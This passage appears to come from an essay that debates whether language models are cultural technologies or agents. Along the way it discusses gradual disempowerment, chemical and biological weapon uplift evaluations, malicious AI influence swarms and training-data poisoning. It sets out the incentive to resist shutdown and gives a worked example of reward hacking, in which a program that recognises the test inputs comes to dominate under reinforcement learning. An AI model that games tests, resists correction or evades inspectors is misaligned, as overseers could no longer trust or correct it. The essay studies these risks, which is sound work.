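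People might notice what was happening and still not stop it, because a company that kept humans in charge might lose to one that didn't, and a country might fear the same. The early stages could also be pleasant. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do every task. People might grow richer while making fewer of the decisions that matter, and only later find that they couldn't afford land, energy or food. All this could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

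The comparison with oil states is the best evidence for this argument, but it is far from conclusive. Norway has had large oil revenues for half a century and is still a democracy. The argument also depends on AI replacing most human work, which may take a very long time. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology because reorganising work around new machines is so hard. A slow change would give people more time to respond, though they might still not do so.

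Kulveit and colleagues don't adopt the framing, and part of their argument contradicts it. They say that people used earlier technologies as tools for taking part in culture, whereas AI could replace human thought in every cultural role. Farrell and colleagues group large models with those earlier technologies, and argue that cultural technologies are useless without people who come up with new things to pass on. If Farrell and colleagues are right, some people will always be needed, and complete disempowerment is unlikely. But a government could ignore most of its citizens while still needing a few thousand inventive ones, so a weaker version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument would still hold.

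The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives another account of slow catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts decisive risk, in which a single overwhelming event such as an AI takeover ends or permanently cripples civilisation, with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms add up. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the accumulative mechanism as a series of less severe disruptions that gradually weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

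A country could survive years of forged videos, hospital computer failures and sudden layoffs, and then be unable to contain a new disease as it once would have, because many people no longer trust the health ministry and hospitals can't share records. Historians might blame the disease, but the earlier harms would also be partly responsible.

Kasirzadeh's account differs from gradual disempowerment in what people should watch for. Kasirzadeh describes institutions weakening until something breaks them, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may thrive while people lose influence over them, so that even a booming economy would not be reassuring.

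Harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people can repair the damage, and societies do repair damage. Farrell and colleagues mention that print led to editors and libel laws, and banking to deposit insurance, though only after people worked hard for these protections. The accumulative account is also hard to test, because almost any harm could count as a contribution to some future collapse. It would be more useful if it included a claim about which disruptions weaken which institutions, and by how much.

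*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people lose power. This seems a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh, since a crisis that crippled governments might also cripple the power stations and chip factories that AI needs. It is less of a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, because in their account the economy that builds AI may be the last thing to suffer.

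### Stored knowledge in the wrong hands

Somebody could use a model to build a weapon without institutions decaying first and without the model having aims of its own. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tests its models for this danger against two thresholds. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, defines them. A model meets the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A model meets the second, CB-2, if it can stand in for the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

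Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having met CB-1, though it says this is hard to establish with full confidence, and judges that the model has not met CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports the same conclusions about that model.

The tests give some idea of what a model offers beyond a library. On a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. In a harmless exercise, five biologists, each working with an expert in language models, planned how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

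The crop exercise suggests why the common objection that dangerous knowledge is already in libraries is only partly reassuring. The generalists could have read the literature on plant disease, but the model found what was relevant, put it together and answered their questions. These are exactly the tasks that large models are good at, according to the framing.

Mythos 5.1 was much worse at producing new ideas. Participants found that it rarely did so and that it kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. Anthropic gives this weakness as one reason it decided that the model doesn't meet CB-2. Someone who accepts the framing would expect this pattern, and would expect the more immediate danger to come from known weapons. The pattern would no longer be reassuring if models became good at discovery.

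There is also room for doubt about the first threshold. The tests mostly assess answers and plans, and a good plan doesn't give anyone the manual skill to carry it out in a laboratory. Some of the model's figures for yields and doses were guesses, and users without the right expertise tended not to catch its mistakes. In this case, those errors may make the model safer than a reliable one would be.

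The evidence on CB-2 is limited too. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, points out that Anthropic's decision depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. Such tests usually have few participants, and experts can disagree sharply. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while another rated it zero. Anthropic says its safeguards, which include automatic filters on dangerous requests, keep the risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

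### Swarms that imitate a public

Propaganda is another form of misuse, and the person directing it may want a model that can act. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they say, adapt to people's responses in real time, need very little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. They are agents in the weaker sense of carrying out a task they were given, and needn't form goals of their own.

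Earlier influence campaigns needed many people. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran an operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think an AI swarm could do better because one operator could run thousands of characters, each using the slang of the community it had joined, and copy whatever worked.

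The main danger they describe is a false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and agreement among a hundred accounts is persuasive if they belong to a hundred people who formed their opinions independently. In the formula for averaging harvest estimates, readers of a swarm's posts assume that ρ is near 0 when it is near 1. Over time, a swarm might also change a community's language, symbols and sense of who belongs.

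Swarms could also affect later models by planting false claims in their training data. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that the programs that collect training text will pick them up. The false claims could persist in models after the campaign ends.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. The harms depend largely on how platforms choose what to show people, and some users are already moving to smaller groups or relying more on outlets they trust. At the extreme, Schroeder and colleagues think coordinated efforts to spread doubt about courts and election officials could make people accept "emergency" measures such as postponed elections. The wrong people would then be in charge, but humans would still be in control. The outcome would be closer to a lasting catastrophe if the new rulers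 also had AI systems to do the work of the citizens they had silenced.

There is little direct evidence of how well a swarm would persuade real people. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training by having it plan and run a simulated influence campaign. The model scored in the range that the company associates with a higher level of concern about manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

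Schroeder and colleagues also raise the possibility that the agents in a swarm could drift into new norms and abandon the constraints their designers gave them. The framing helps explain how people can misuse a model, and how institutions can come to depend on one until nobody is really in control. But it doesn't explain how a model could work against the people operating it, though it leaves open the possibility that some other kind of AI might one day be an agent. A government that had learned from the famine would send inspectors to check its harvest figures, but it would need a different theory to judge whether the model that compiled those figures might try to deceive the inspectors.

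## The view that the framing dismisses dangers it has not refuted

Farrell and Shalizi don't offer such a theory or claim to have refuted anyone else's. In *AI as Social Technology*, they write that they aren't trying to test their approach against accounts centred on human-level or superhuman AI. They say such a test "would load the dice heavily in our favor", since a detailed description is almost bound to be more accurate than a stylised argument, though often far less useful. Farrell also wrote openly, in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, that the framing "pushes Singularity thinking to one side" to make room for changes in culture and society.

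Critics can object that Farrell and his colleagues set aside the danger of rogue agents without first finding out whether it is small. People who fear rogue agents don't seem to have published a direct reply to the *Science* article or to the 2026 essay, so most of their case has to come from arguments about language models in general, some of them older than the article.

### The model and the system around it

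Farrell and colleagues mostly describe pretraining when they explain how large models work. They mention the workers who rate a model's answers, but as one more way people contribute to the result. The fear of rogue agents is about a larger system made up of the model, its later training, its tools and its task. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) draws this distinction ("The predictor is unchanged; the system is not"), though it discusses popular beliefs and not this framing in particular.

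Suppose a company asks a model to keep its website running. The model writes a command to check the disk. A program runs the command and adds the result, "98% full", to the text. The model then predicts what would follow a report of a nearly full disk, and writes a command to delete some old files. If *h* is the text so far, *a* the command and *o* whatever comes back, each turn of the loop does two things:

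the model samples *a* from P(*a* | *h*)

the program replaces *h* with *h*, *a*, *o*

Every *a* is a sample of text, as Shalizi says. But *o*, which has no equivalent in a card catalogue, comes from the computer the model is acting on and depends on what the model did.

Shalizi's remark that language models have less of a goal than a thermostat illustrates the problem well. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a two-metal strip that bends as it warms. The strip has no goal either, but once it is wired to a boiler, the room stays at about 20°C even when the weather turns cold. Someone who had studied only the strip could correctly say that it wasn't trying to keep anything warm, but would be wrong to conclude that the heating system doesn't keep the room warm.

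The website loop also meets part of the framing's own standard for an agent. It perceives and acts on something that changes, and does something different when the disk report comes in, but it doesn't choose a new goal, since the company chose the task. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate in linguistics, similarly allows that simple next-word predictors might have no goals of their own, but suggests that an AI agent may be in a setting that requires it to have some, such as helping a user write code that works.

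Farrell and colleagues could reply that they have never ignored the wider system. They point out that even the newest models that reason step by step regularly start from a dialogue with a human user. They could therefore object to an analysis that includes the model and its tools but leaves out the people who gave it the job. Timaite and Castelle, of the University of Warwick, dispute the common assumption in AI research that agency is purely a property of an individual. If they are right, any purpose the website loop has may belong to a wider system that includes the company, its staff and its software.

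This is a useful way to think about responsibility, but it gives less reason to feel safe. The employee who set the task in the morning may not check it until the evening, and by then the loop could have deleted many files.

### Predicting people who plan

A second argument is that pretraining rewards a model for working out plans, even though it is trained only to predict text. Suppose a woman planning her daughter's wedding by email has sent out invitations, and the caterer asks how many guests to expect. Knowing that she can't give a number until people reply helps a model predict that she will probably ask the caterer to wait. A model that represents which tasks depend on which others will therefore predict her emails better than one that only knows how emails usually sound.

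*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a 2023 dialogue between two invented characters, contains a more extreme example. Doomimir, the pessimist, says that language models are "predictors, not imitators", and that predicting human text takes superhuman abilities. He imagines training text that lists passwords or other messages, each printed after its SHA-256 hash, a string of apparently random characters computed from the message. Anyone can compute the hash, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the message from it. Whoever made the list started with the messages, but a model reading from left to right gets each hash first and would have to reverse it to predict the message that follows.

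If the message is a random 20-digit number, a model that gives each digit a probability of one in ten loses 20 × ln 10, or about 46 points. A model that could break the hash would lose almost nothing. In the earlier formula, those 46 points come from the mismatch D(*p* ‖ *q*), not from the unpredictability of the text, because the hash already determines which number follows. So a model that reached *q* = *p* would have an ability that the people who wrote the text lacked.

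Simplicia, the more hopeful character, accepts this as a point about the limit but doesn't think it tells us much about real systems. She says deep learning learns to get from "I spilled something" to "find sponge" from data, rather than by search, as in cracking a hash. Gopnik gave Cowen much the same answer about reasoning. The answer seems right about the models Simplicia was discussing, but accepting it means granting that they can produce plans, since a robot that fetches a sponge has carried out a plan whether the plan came from data or from search.

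The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks that people who call models mere predictors confuse how a system learned with what it does. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published in 2026, he points out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people doing a maths problem aren't thinking about having children, and some monks take vows of celibacy. He also cites predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. If so, learning by prediction is compatible with planning, since people do both.

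Alexander was arguing against the claim that models are "stochastic parrots", which isn't quite what Gopnik and her colleagues say. But his point applies to Shalizi's stronger claim that models aren't planning systems. Researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude to see how it predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it represents quantities such as its position in the line as spirals in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the spirals to compare them. Counting characters isn't planning, but the example is evidence that training on prediction can produce procedures that nobody designed and that a description of the training wouldn't reveal.

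Simplicia gives a simpler example, addition on a clock with 59 hours, where 58 + 3 makes 2. A small network trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible sums also gets the rest right, because it has learned a method for adding. Nobody could have worked out from the scoring rule alone that it would learn a method rather than a table of answers.

Shalizi answers these arguments by calling the appearance of reasoning and planning "embers of autoregression", autoregression being the prediction of each token from the ones before it. On this view, a model seems to plan because it has absorbed so many written plans, and it should do worse as problems become less like anything people have written about. This claim is testable and may be true of many models. But it concerns how well models plan and how far the ability extends, and calling them predictors doesn't show that it is true.

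Being able to plan also isn't the same as having an aim. Surprisingly, Doomimir himself insists on this. He dismisses a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4 agrees to let people correct it, because with a different prompt the model would claim to be a cat or a rock. He compares the model to a captured alien forced to act in a play. If the director worries that the alien will rebel after the show, her character's obedience shouldn't reassure him.

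Shalizi and Doomimir therefore agree that what a model writes is poor evidence of what, if anything, it wants. Shalizi uses this point against people who are frightened when a model writes threats, but it is an equally good reason not to be reassured when a model writes that it is happy to be switched off. Simplicia objects to the comparison because the alien was already an animal with drives of her own before anyone taught her the lines, whereas a network is only a fitted curve. Doomimir replies, in effect, that learned functions can still kill people.

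### Harm without desires

Doomimir's question suggests that beliefs and desires may not matter much here. Elsewhere in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, he defines an intelligent agent as "just a physical system that computes plans". Simplicia, who disagrees with him about almost everything else, says that a simulation of an agent is an agent. She adds that somebody could connect GPT-4 to a command line so that it would actually shut itself off when its character agreed to. A character that decided to copy itself could presumably do so too.

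More exactly, on this behavioural account, a system is an agent with respect to an outcome if it brings that outcome about in most of a given range of circumstances, by doing different things in different circumstances. The website loop qualifies if it keeps the site up when the disk is full and also when a supplier's server fails. The definition doesn't depend on what the loop believes or wants.

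This account of agency is very broad and arguably counts rivers as agents, since they reach the sea by whatever route the land allows. But engineers can build flood walls without knowing whether a river has intentions. Shalizi may be right that producing text about an agent isn't the same as having intentions, but a reliable enough loop could still do what people fear.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) defends a similar separation between mechanism and behaviour. It reports experiments on how models respond to rare anomalies, and considers the objection that the models are only predicting tokens. It argues that token prediction describes how the models produce their answers but can't explain why three models with different training behaved differently, since all three were predicting tokens.

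The best reply in defense of the framing is that desires matter because they help us predict what a system will do. Suppose a system chooses the plan most likely to complete its task. If it has a 90% chance of finishing when left on and a 10% chance when switched off, it will choose plans that keep it on, whatever the task is. If one way of staying on is blocked, it will search for another. Doomimir calls this a "convergent instrumental incentive", because very different goals lead to it. A system that only samples likely text has no such incentive. It might write that it refuses to be switched off, but nothing would make it keep trying to stay on.

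Simplicia's experiments fit this reply. When she told GPT-4 to be an obsessive pizza chef, it said it minded having the oven off for a week, but it obeyed when she commanded it to. That is only one person's account of one model from 2023. Farrell and Shalizi's evidence that models grow less coherent as they reason is more recent. They add that scaling can't readily fix this, which matters because the danger Doomimir describes requires a system that consistently follows a long plan.

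Small changes in reliability greatly affect long plans. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it has about a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is about 90%. These figures assume that any mistake ruins the plan, but a model running in a loop that reads error messages can often recover. Incoherence might therefore decrease as products improve. Until then it offers little reassurance, because a confused system with access to a power station could do a lot of damage without pursuing any goal.

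I think it is fair to say that the behavioural argument beats the claim that systems without desires can't be dangerous.

It doesn't establish that any current model would keep working against people trying to correct it. That depends on how later training changes a model and how models behave when they have real tools.

### Calling agents hypothetical

Farrell and colleagues call AI systems that are more like agents "hypothetical", and they want the main debate to be about the models that exist. But they don't hold their own concerns to this standard. Much of what Farrell and Shalizi write about bureaucracy is about things that haven't happened yet, including their "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies equipped with language models will be harder to control than critics fear and proponents hope. If they can speculate about bureaucracies, it is hard to see why people who fear rogue agents should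 have to show that one already exists.

The word "hypothetical" has also become harder to apply. James Evans, who co-wrote the *Science* article, wrote *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) with Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas. The paper describes "recursive agent ecologies" that are already starting to fork and collaborate at scale. It may mean agents in the software industry's weaker sense, so Evans needn't have changed his mind about whether models meet the stricter standard, but the systems it describes already exist.

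Some people who fear rogue AI don't expect it to come from language models. In the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), one participant argues that language models don't do anything like the open-ended learning that people do over long periods. The participant thinks a system able to match what civilisation has built over the centuries would need ruthless agency, or would create it along the way. Someone with this view could accept nearly everything Gopnik says about large models and still fear rogue AI just as much.

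One way to treat both sides alike is to ask what a precaution would be worth. Here is an example with invented numbers. An overseer is 90% sure that the denial of agency is right. If it is wrong, there is a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost 1,000 units. A precaution costing 10 units would halve that chance. The expected saving is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 2.5

which is less than 10, so the overseer should turn the precaution down. Now suppose that the chance of disaster, if the denial is wrong, is 30%. The saving becomes

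0.10 × 0.30 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 15

and the precaution is worth buying. The overseer is exactly as confident as before that models aren't agents. The decision changes at a 20% chance of disaster, and someone who only asks whether a model is an agent or a cultural technology will never find out which side of that line they are on.

The framing's defenders can use the same arithmetic. Suppose spending another 10 units would halve a 40% chance of a present harm costing 100 units, such as a benefits system that wrongly cuts people off. That would save 20 units on average, compared with 15 for the other harm. An overseer with only 10 units to spend should deal with the benefits system, even though the other harm is ten times as bad. With 20 units, the overseer should pay for both.

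They can also object that sums like these can justify anything. If somebody imagines a disaster with a loss of a trillion units and gives it a one-in-a-billion chance, halving that chance saves 500 units on average, and the benefits system never gets any money. Nobody could check a probability that small, and anyone who lost the argument could imagine a bigger disaster. This is a serious problem for arguments that rest on tiny probabilities. It is much less of a problem for the overseer with the 30% figure, for whom the overall chance of disaster is 3%, which is higher than the chance of a house fire that people insure against.

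The 30% is hard to justify because there is no record of past cases to count, and Farrell and Shalizi complain that debates about AI keep getting dragged into "irresolvable fights" over timelines. But an overseer who leaves the number out and refuses the precaution is acting as if the number were low.

The overseer could also pay to learn more. If the 5% and 30% figures seem equally likely to be right, their average is 17.5%, which gives an expected saving of 8.75 units, slightly less than the precaution costs. But suppose a study costing 1 unit would reveal which figure is correct. There is a 50% chance that it would show 30%, in which case the overseer would buy the precaution for an expected net gain of 5 units. The study is therefore worth 2.5 units on average, more than twice its cost. So even an overseer who is 90% sure that models aren't agents, and who wouldn't pay for the precaution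 today, has a good reason to pay for research on what training does to models.

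## Whether reinforcement learning makes a text model into an agent

Most research on how later training changes models is about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers. If reinforcement learning only brings out what was already in the training text, Shalizi's comparison of a model to a card catalogue is still fair. If it teaches the model to get results, the comparison fits the model only at an early stage of its training.

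### Likelihood and reward

The two kinds of training maximise different things. If θ stands for the model's parameters, pretraining maximises

the sum of log P_θ(*t*) over all the training texts *t*

and reinforcement learning maximises

*J*(θ) = the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) over prompts *x* and answers *y* that the model itself samples

where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for giving answer *y* to prompt *x*. In pretraining, an answer that nobody has written down counts for nothing, however good it is. In reinforcement learning, it earns the full reward if it passes the check, and a sentence copied perfectly from a respected textbook earns nothing if it is wrong.

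A common method compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a maths problem and four are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, the algorithm has no difference to learn from. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA trained a small model this way for about 16,000 GPU-hours. NVIDIA mostly sampled 16 answers per problem and skipped problems that the model always or never solved.

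Rewards can come from people or from a program. Farrell and colleagues discuss the first kind, in which workers rate a model's answers. A model trained on these ratings still passes on people's preferences, so this training fits the framing well. NVIDIA used verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check. Its training set included 40,000 competition maths problems and 24,000 programming problems. For maths, the reward was 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else. For programming, it was the share of tests that the model's program passed. People wrote the problems and the tests, but the rewards didn't depend on anyone liking or reading the answers.

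### How far training can move a model

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model, which helps to keep training stable. In the simplest version, they maximise

average reward − β × D(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the old model's distribution over answers and π is the new model's. D is the same kind of divergence that measured the mismatch with human text in pretraining, and β sets the size of the penalty.

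For a single prompt, the best π is easy to find. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so *r*(*y*) − β log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] has to be the same for every answer *y*. Rearranging gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

In words, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its reward.

Suppose β = 0.1 and one answer, with an old probability of 0.001, gets a reward of 1, while every other answer gets 0. The rewarded answer's weight becomes 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22, and the other answers have a combined weight of 0.999. Its new probability is therefore about 22/23, or 0.96. If the rewarded answer had started at 10⁻¹², its new probability would be about two in a hundred million, which is still negligible.

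Both sides can use this result. Someone who thinks of models as catalogues can say training has only reweighted the old distribution, so the old model could have written anything the new one writes. Someone who fears rogue agents can say the model now nearly always does something it used to do once in a thousand tries. Nobody should let a model run a ship if the ship's computer in its stories locks the crew out 96 times in 100, though one time in a thousand would be a curiosity.

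Being "only reweighted" also limits a model less than it sounds. A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, however small, so any language model is a reweighting of any other with the same vocabulary. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning adds little to a model, but they accept that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an infeasible amount of computing.

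Whether the answer that began with a probability of 10⁻¹² stays rare depends on the strength of the penalty, β. It stays rare only if β is above about 0.036, the value at which e^(1/β) equals 10¹². NVIDIA set β at 0.0001. It also occasionally replaced the old model in the penalty with a recent copy of the model in training. Even with β at 0.1, three full rounds of this would multiply the answer's weight by e³⁰ and raise its probability from 10⁻¹² to about 91%.

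The formula describes where training would end up if the model could try everything. In practice, the model has to write an answer before it can earn a reward for it, and this is a separate reason why very rare answers stay rare. An answer with a probability of 0.001 turns up in about one in 63 groups of 16, but one with a probability of 10⁻¹² would turn up in about one in 60 billion. Even a reward may not be enough, since *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) disputes the assumption that models can learn any example on which they earn one.

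Statisticians "tilt" a distribution when they multiply it by an exponential. Shalizi uses the same word in his footnote about deliberately departing from the training text. His example is a hobbyist who trained an image model almost entirely on pictures that earlier versions of the model had made, until it produced scenes from a fantasy world. He doesn't discuss whether a model tilted towards getting results would still lack goals.

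### When the reward is wrong

Rewards are stand-ins for what developers want, and a model can sometimes earn them in ways the developers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. NVIDIA's report mentions models that score well with a learned reward model by being superficially polite or needlessly wordy. It presents verifiable rewards as free of this weakness, which seems too optimistic.

Suppose the reward is the share of tests passed, as in NVIDIA's programming problems. On a hard problem, a model has a probability of 0.01 of writing an honest program that passes half the tests, and 0.001 of writing one that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, and so passes every test. Everything else earns 0. With β = 0.1, the honest program's weight becomes 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.5, and the cheat's becomes 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22. The cheat starts out a tenth as likely as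 the honest program but ends up about 15 times as likely, making up 90% of what the model writes.

Nothing in this example requires the model to want to cheat, and the human text didn't make cheating typical. The reward did.

Checks don't always fail like this. To see whether their models had been guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest maths problems the models could solve. On one set, the model with reinforcement learning had answered 25 such problems correctly, and for 23 of them at least one of its solutions was sound.

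The formula treats each prompt separately, but in training all prompts share the same parameters. The smoothing that lets a model answer prompts it has never seen can therefore also spread the effects of a reward to other prompts. A model that learns to cheat on one set of tests may cheat on others that it treats as similar, which might be other programming tests or any situation in which somebody checks its work. The second would be far worse for anyone relying on inspections, and calling the model a cultural technology doesn't help rule it out.

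### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or draws out ones they already had. Much of the argument uses a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, then its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

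Suppose a base model solves each of two problems one time in 20. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem nine times in ten and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@100 falls from over 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models, on maths, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 tries than its trained version. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training went on, while the share solved within 256 tries fell. Adding a small drift penalty didn't preserve the base model's range. Compared with training without the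 penalty, the share solved in one try was about the same, and the share solved within 128 tries was much lower.

They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already in the base models. Their results are good evidence about what those models could ever do, but people who worry about a model's actions usually have more reason to care about pass@1, the rate at which it succeeds on a single attempt. A system that could break into a bank once in 256 attempts would probably get caught before it succeeded. If training raised its success rate to one in two, it would be a much more serious threat, even if it had learned nothing new.

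The best-known opposing claim comes from ProRL, a project behind NVIDIA's small model. It reported that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve, according to *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026). Yang, an independent researcher, compared 20 models, including a later version called ProRL v2, with the models they started from. Yang divided each improvement into gains from finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries. Solving those problems never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. On physics problems, ProRL v2's whole gain at the token limit used in its training came from finishing in time.

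These results count against the larger claims for prolonged training, but eight tries is a small number and most of the models were small. All of the starting models could already reason at length, and Yang notes that training on other models' written reasoning had already widened what they could do. Some of those other models, such as DeepSeek-R1, had been trained partly with reinforcement learning, so the starting models may already have had some of what it can add.

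Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where training makes a difference. They ran a base model and its trained version together on 120 problems from an American maths competition. The base model wrote the answers, but where the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. These substitutions, at only about 4% of positions, raised the success rate from 10% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model start with the word "Alright" produced about a third of the gain. Making its likely answers likelier, without using the trained model, brought no consistent gain on these problems.

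The base model wrote 96% of the text, which fits the catalogue view. But the trained model supplied the text at the points where an answer could go in different directions, and a few changes there can lead to a very different answer. The answers also grew to nearly twice the base model's usual length.

Much of the remaining dispute is about combining skills. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned two functions, *f* and *g*, separately. Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)), which the researchers had kept out of the earlier training. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Models that had already seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, but models that knew only the separate parts didn't improve at all. In *OMEGA* (2025), models got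 better at familiar kinds of maths problem, but their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

Qu thinks the answer depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning makes them common, but if it can do every step and never combines them, there may be nothing to reward. In Qu's tests on three small models, some failed to improve for this reason even though they could do each step reliably. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough for them to start improving.

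This explains much of the disagreement, including the finding in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) that the order of training matters. Reinforcement learning right after pretraining improved both pass@1 and pass@32, but after training on worked solutions it mostly sharpened abilities the model already had. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the debate as unresolved and suggests that new behaviour is most likely near the edge of what a base model can do.

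The difference between sharpening an old ability and gaining a new one may also be smaller than it looks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models build new solutions by getting better at sub-tasks they can already solve. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a billion tries. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed about 21% of the time. The old model could already do each step some of the time, but anyone sampling it would almost certainly never have seen it solve the whole problem.

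Results for models that use tools are also mixed. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent trained to search for information, whose best result in two attempts beat its base model's best in 16. That looks like a new ability, but 16 attempts may be too few to tell, since Yue's base models sometimes needed hundreds to catch up. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracked 60 skills in agents that work by typing commands. Skills that were rare before training mostly stayed rare, and training seemed mainly to change how the agents chose and combined skills.

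If that is generally true, it supports the cultural-technology view that models get their abilities from people. It is much weaker support for the claim that models aren't agents, because a person planning a wedding also mostly recombines things they already know how to do, and that person is still an agent.

### Learning by acting

Yue and colleagues think reinforcement learning might add more if models explored better and acted on an environment over many turns. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, expect something like this to happen. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they describe today's models as products of an "era of human data", trained on human text and on experts' examples and preferences. They predict that a new generation of agents will "acquire superhuman capabilities" by learning mostly from experience.

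The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects this prediction to Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson". Sutton argued that the biggest advances in AI had come from machines that learn for themselves using a lot of computing power, rather than from researchers building in their own insights. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, also links the new essay to AlphaProof, the pair's project at Google DeepMind.

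Games are the best evidence for their view. Programs that learned Go by reinforcement found new strategies and beat the best human players. Even a complete catalogue of human games wouldn't contain a move nobody had thought of, but a program that plays against itself can try the move and see who wins.

This seriously challenges the classification, because such a program finds things out for itself rather than passing on what people have found out, as a cultural technology does. In Yiu and colleagues' terms, it has moved from transmission towards truth-seeking.

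Go is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, though. A player has at most 361 places to put a stone, the rules determine who won, and a computer can play millions of games without hurting anyone. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, perhaps thousands of times in a row, and outside maths and programming there is often no quick way to tell whether it chose well. It also can't learn a task like planning a wedding by carrying it out a million times and comparing the results.

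Gopnik and the pair may disagree less than they seem to. She thinks that learning from human text doesn't produce an agent, and they think it won't produce superhuman ability without experience. The difficulty for her view is that the other kind of AI, which she allows might one day be an agent, may not be a separate invention. Developers could start with a language model and keep training it through its own actions, with no clear point at which it changed from a cultural technology into an agent.

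### Hot messes

A system trained on its own actions would be more worrying if it pursued something consistently. Farrell and Shalizi's evidence that models instead become "hot messes" comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one try to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The error is all bias if the model picks the same wrong answer every time, and mostly variance if it picks a different wrong answer each time. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

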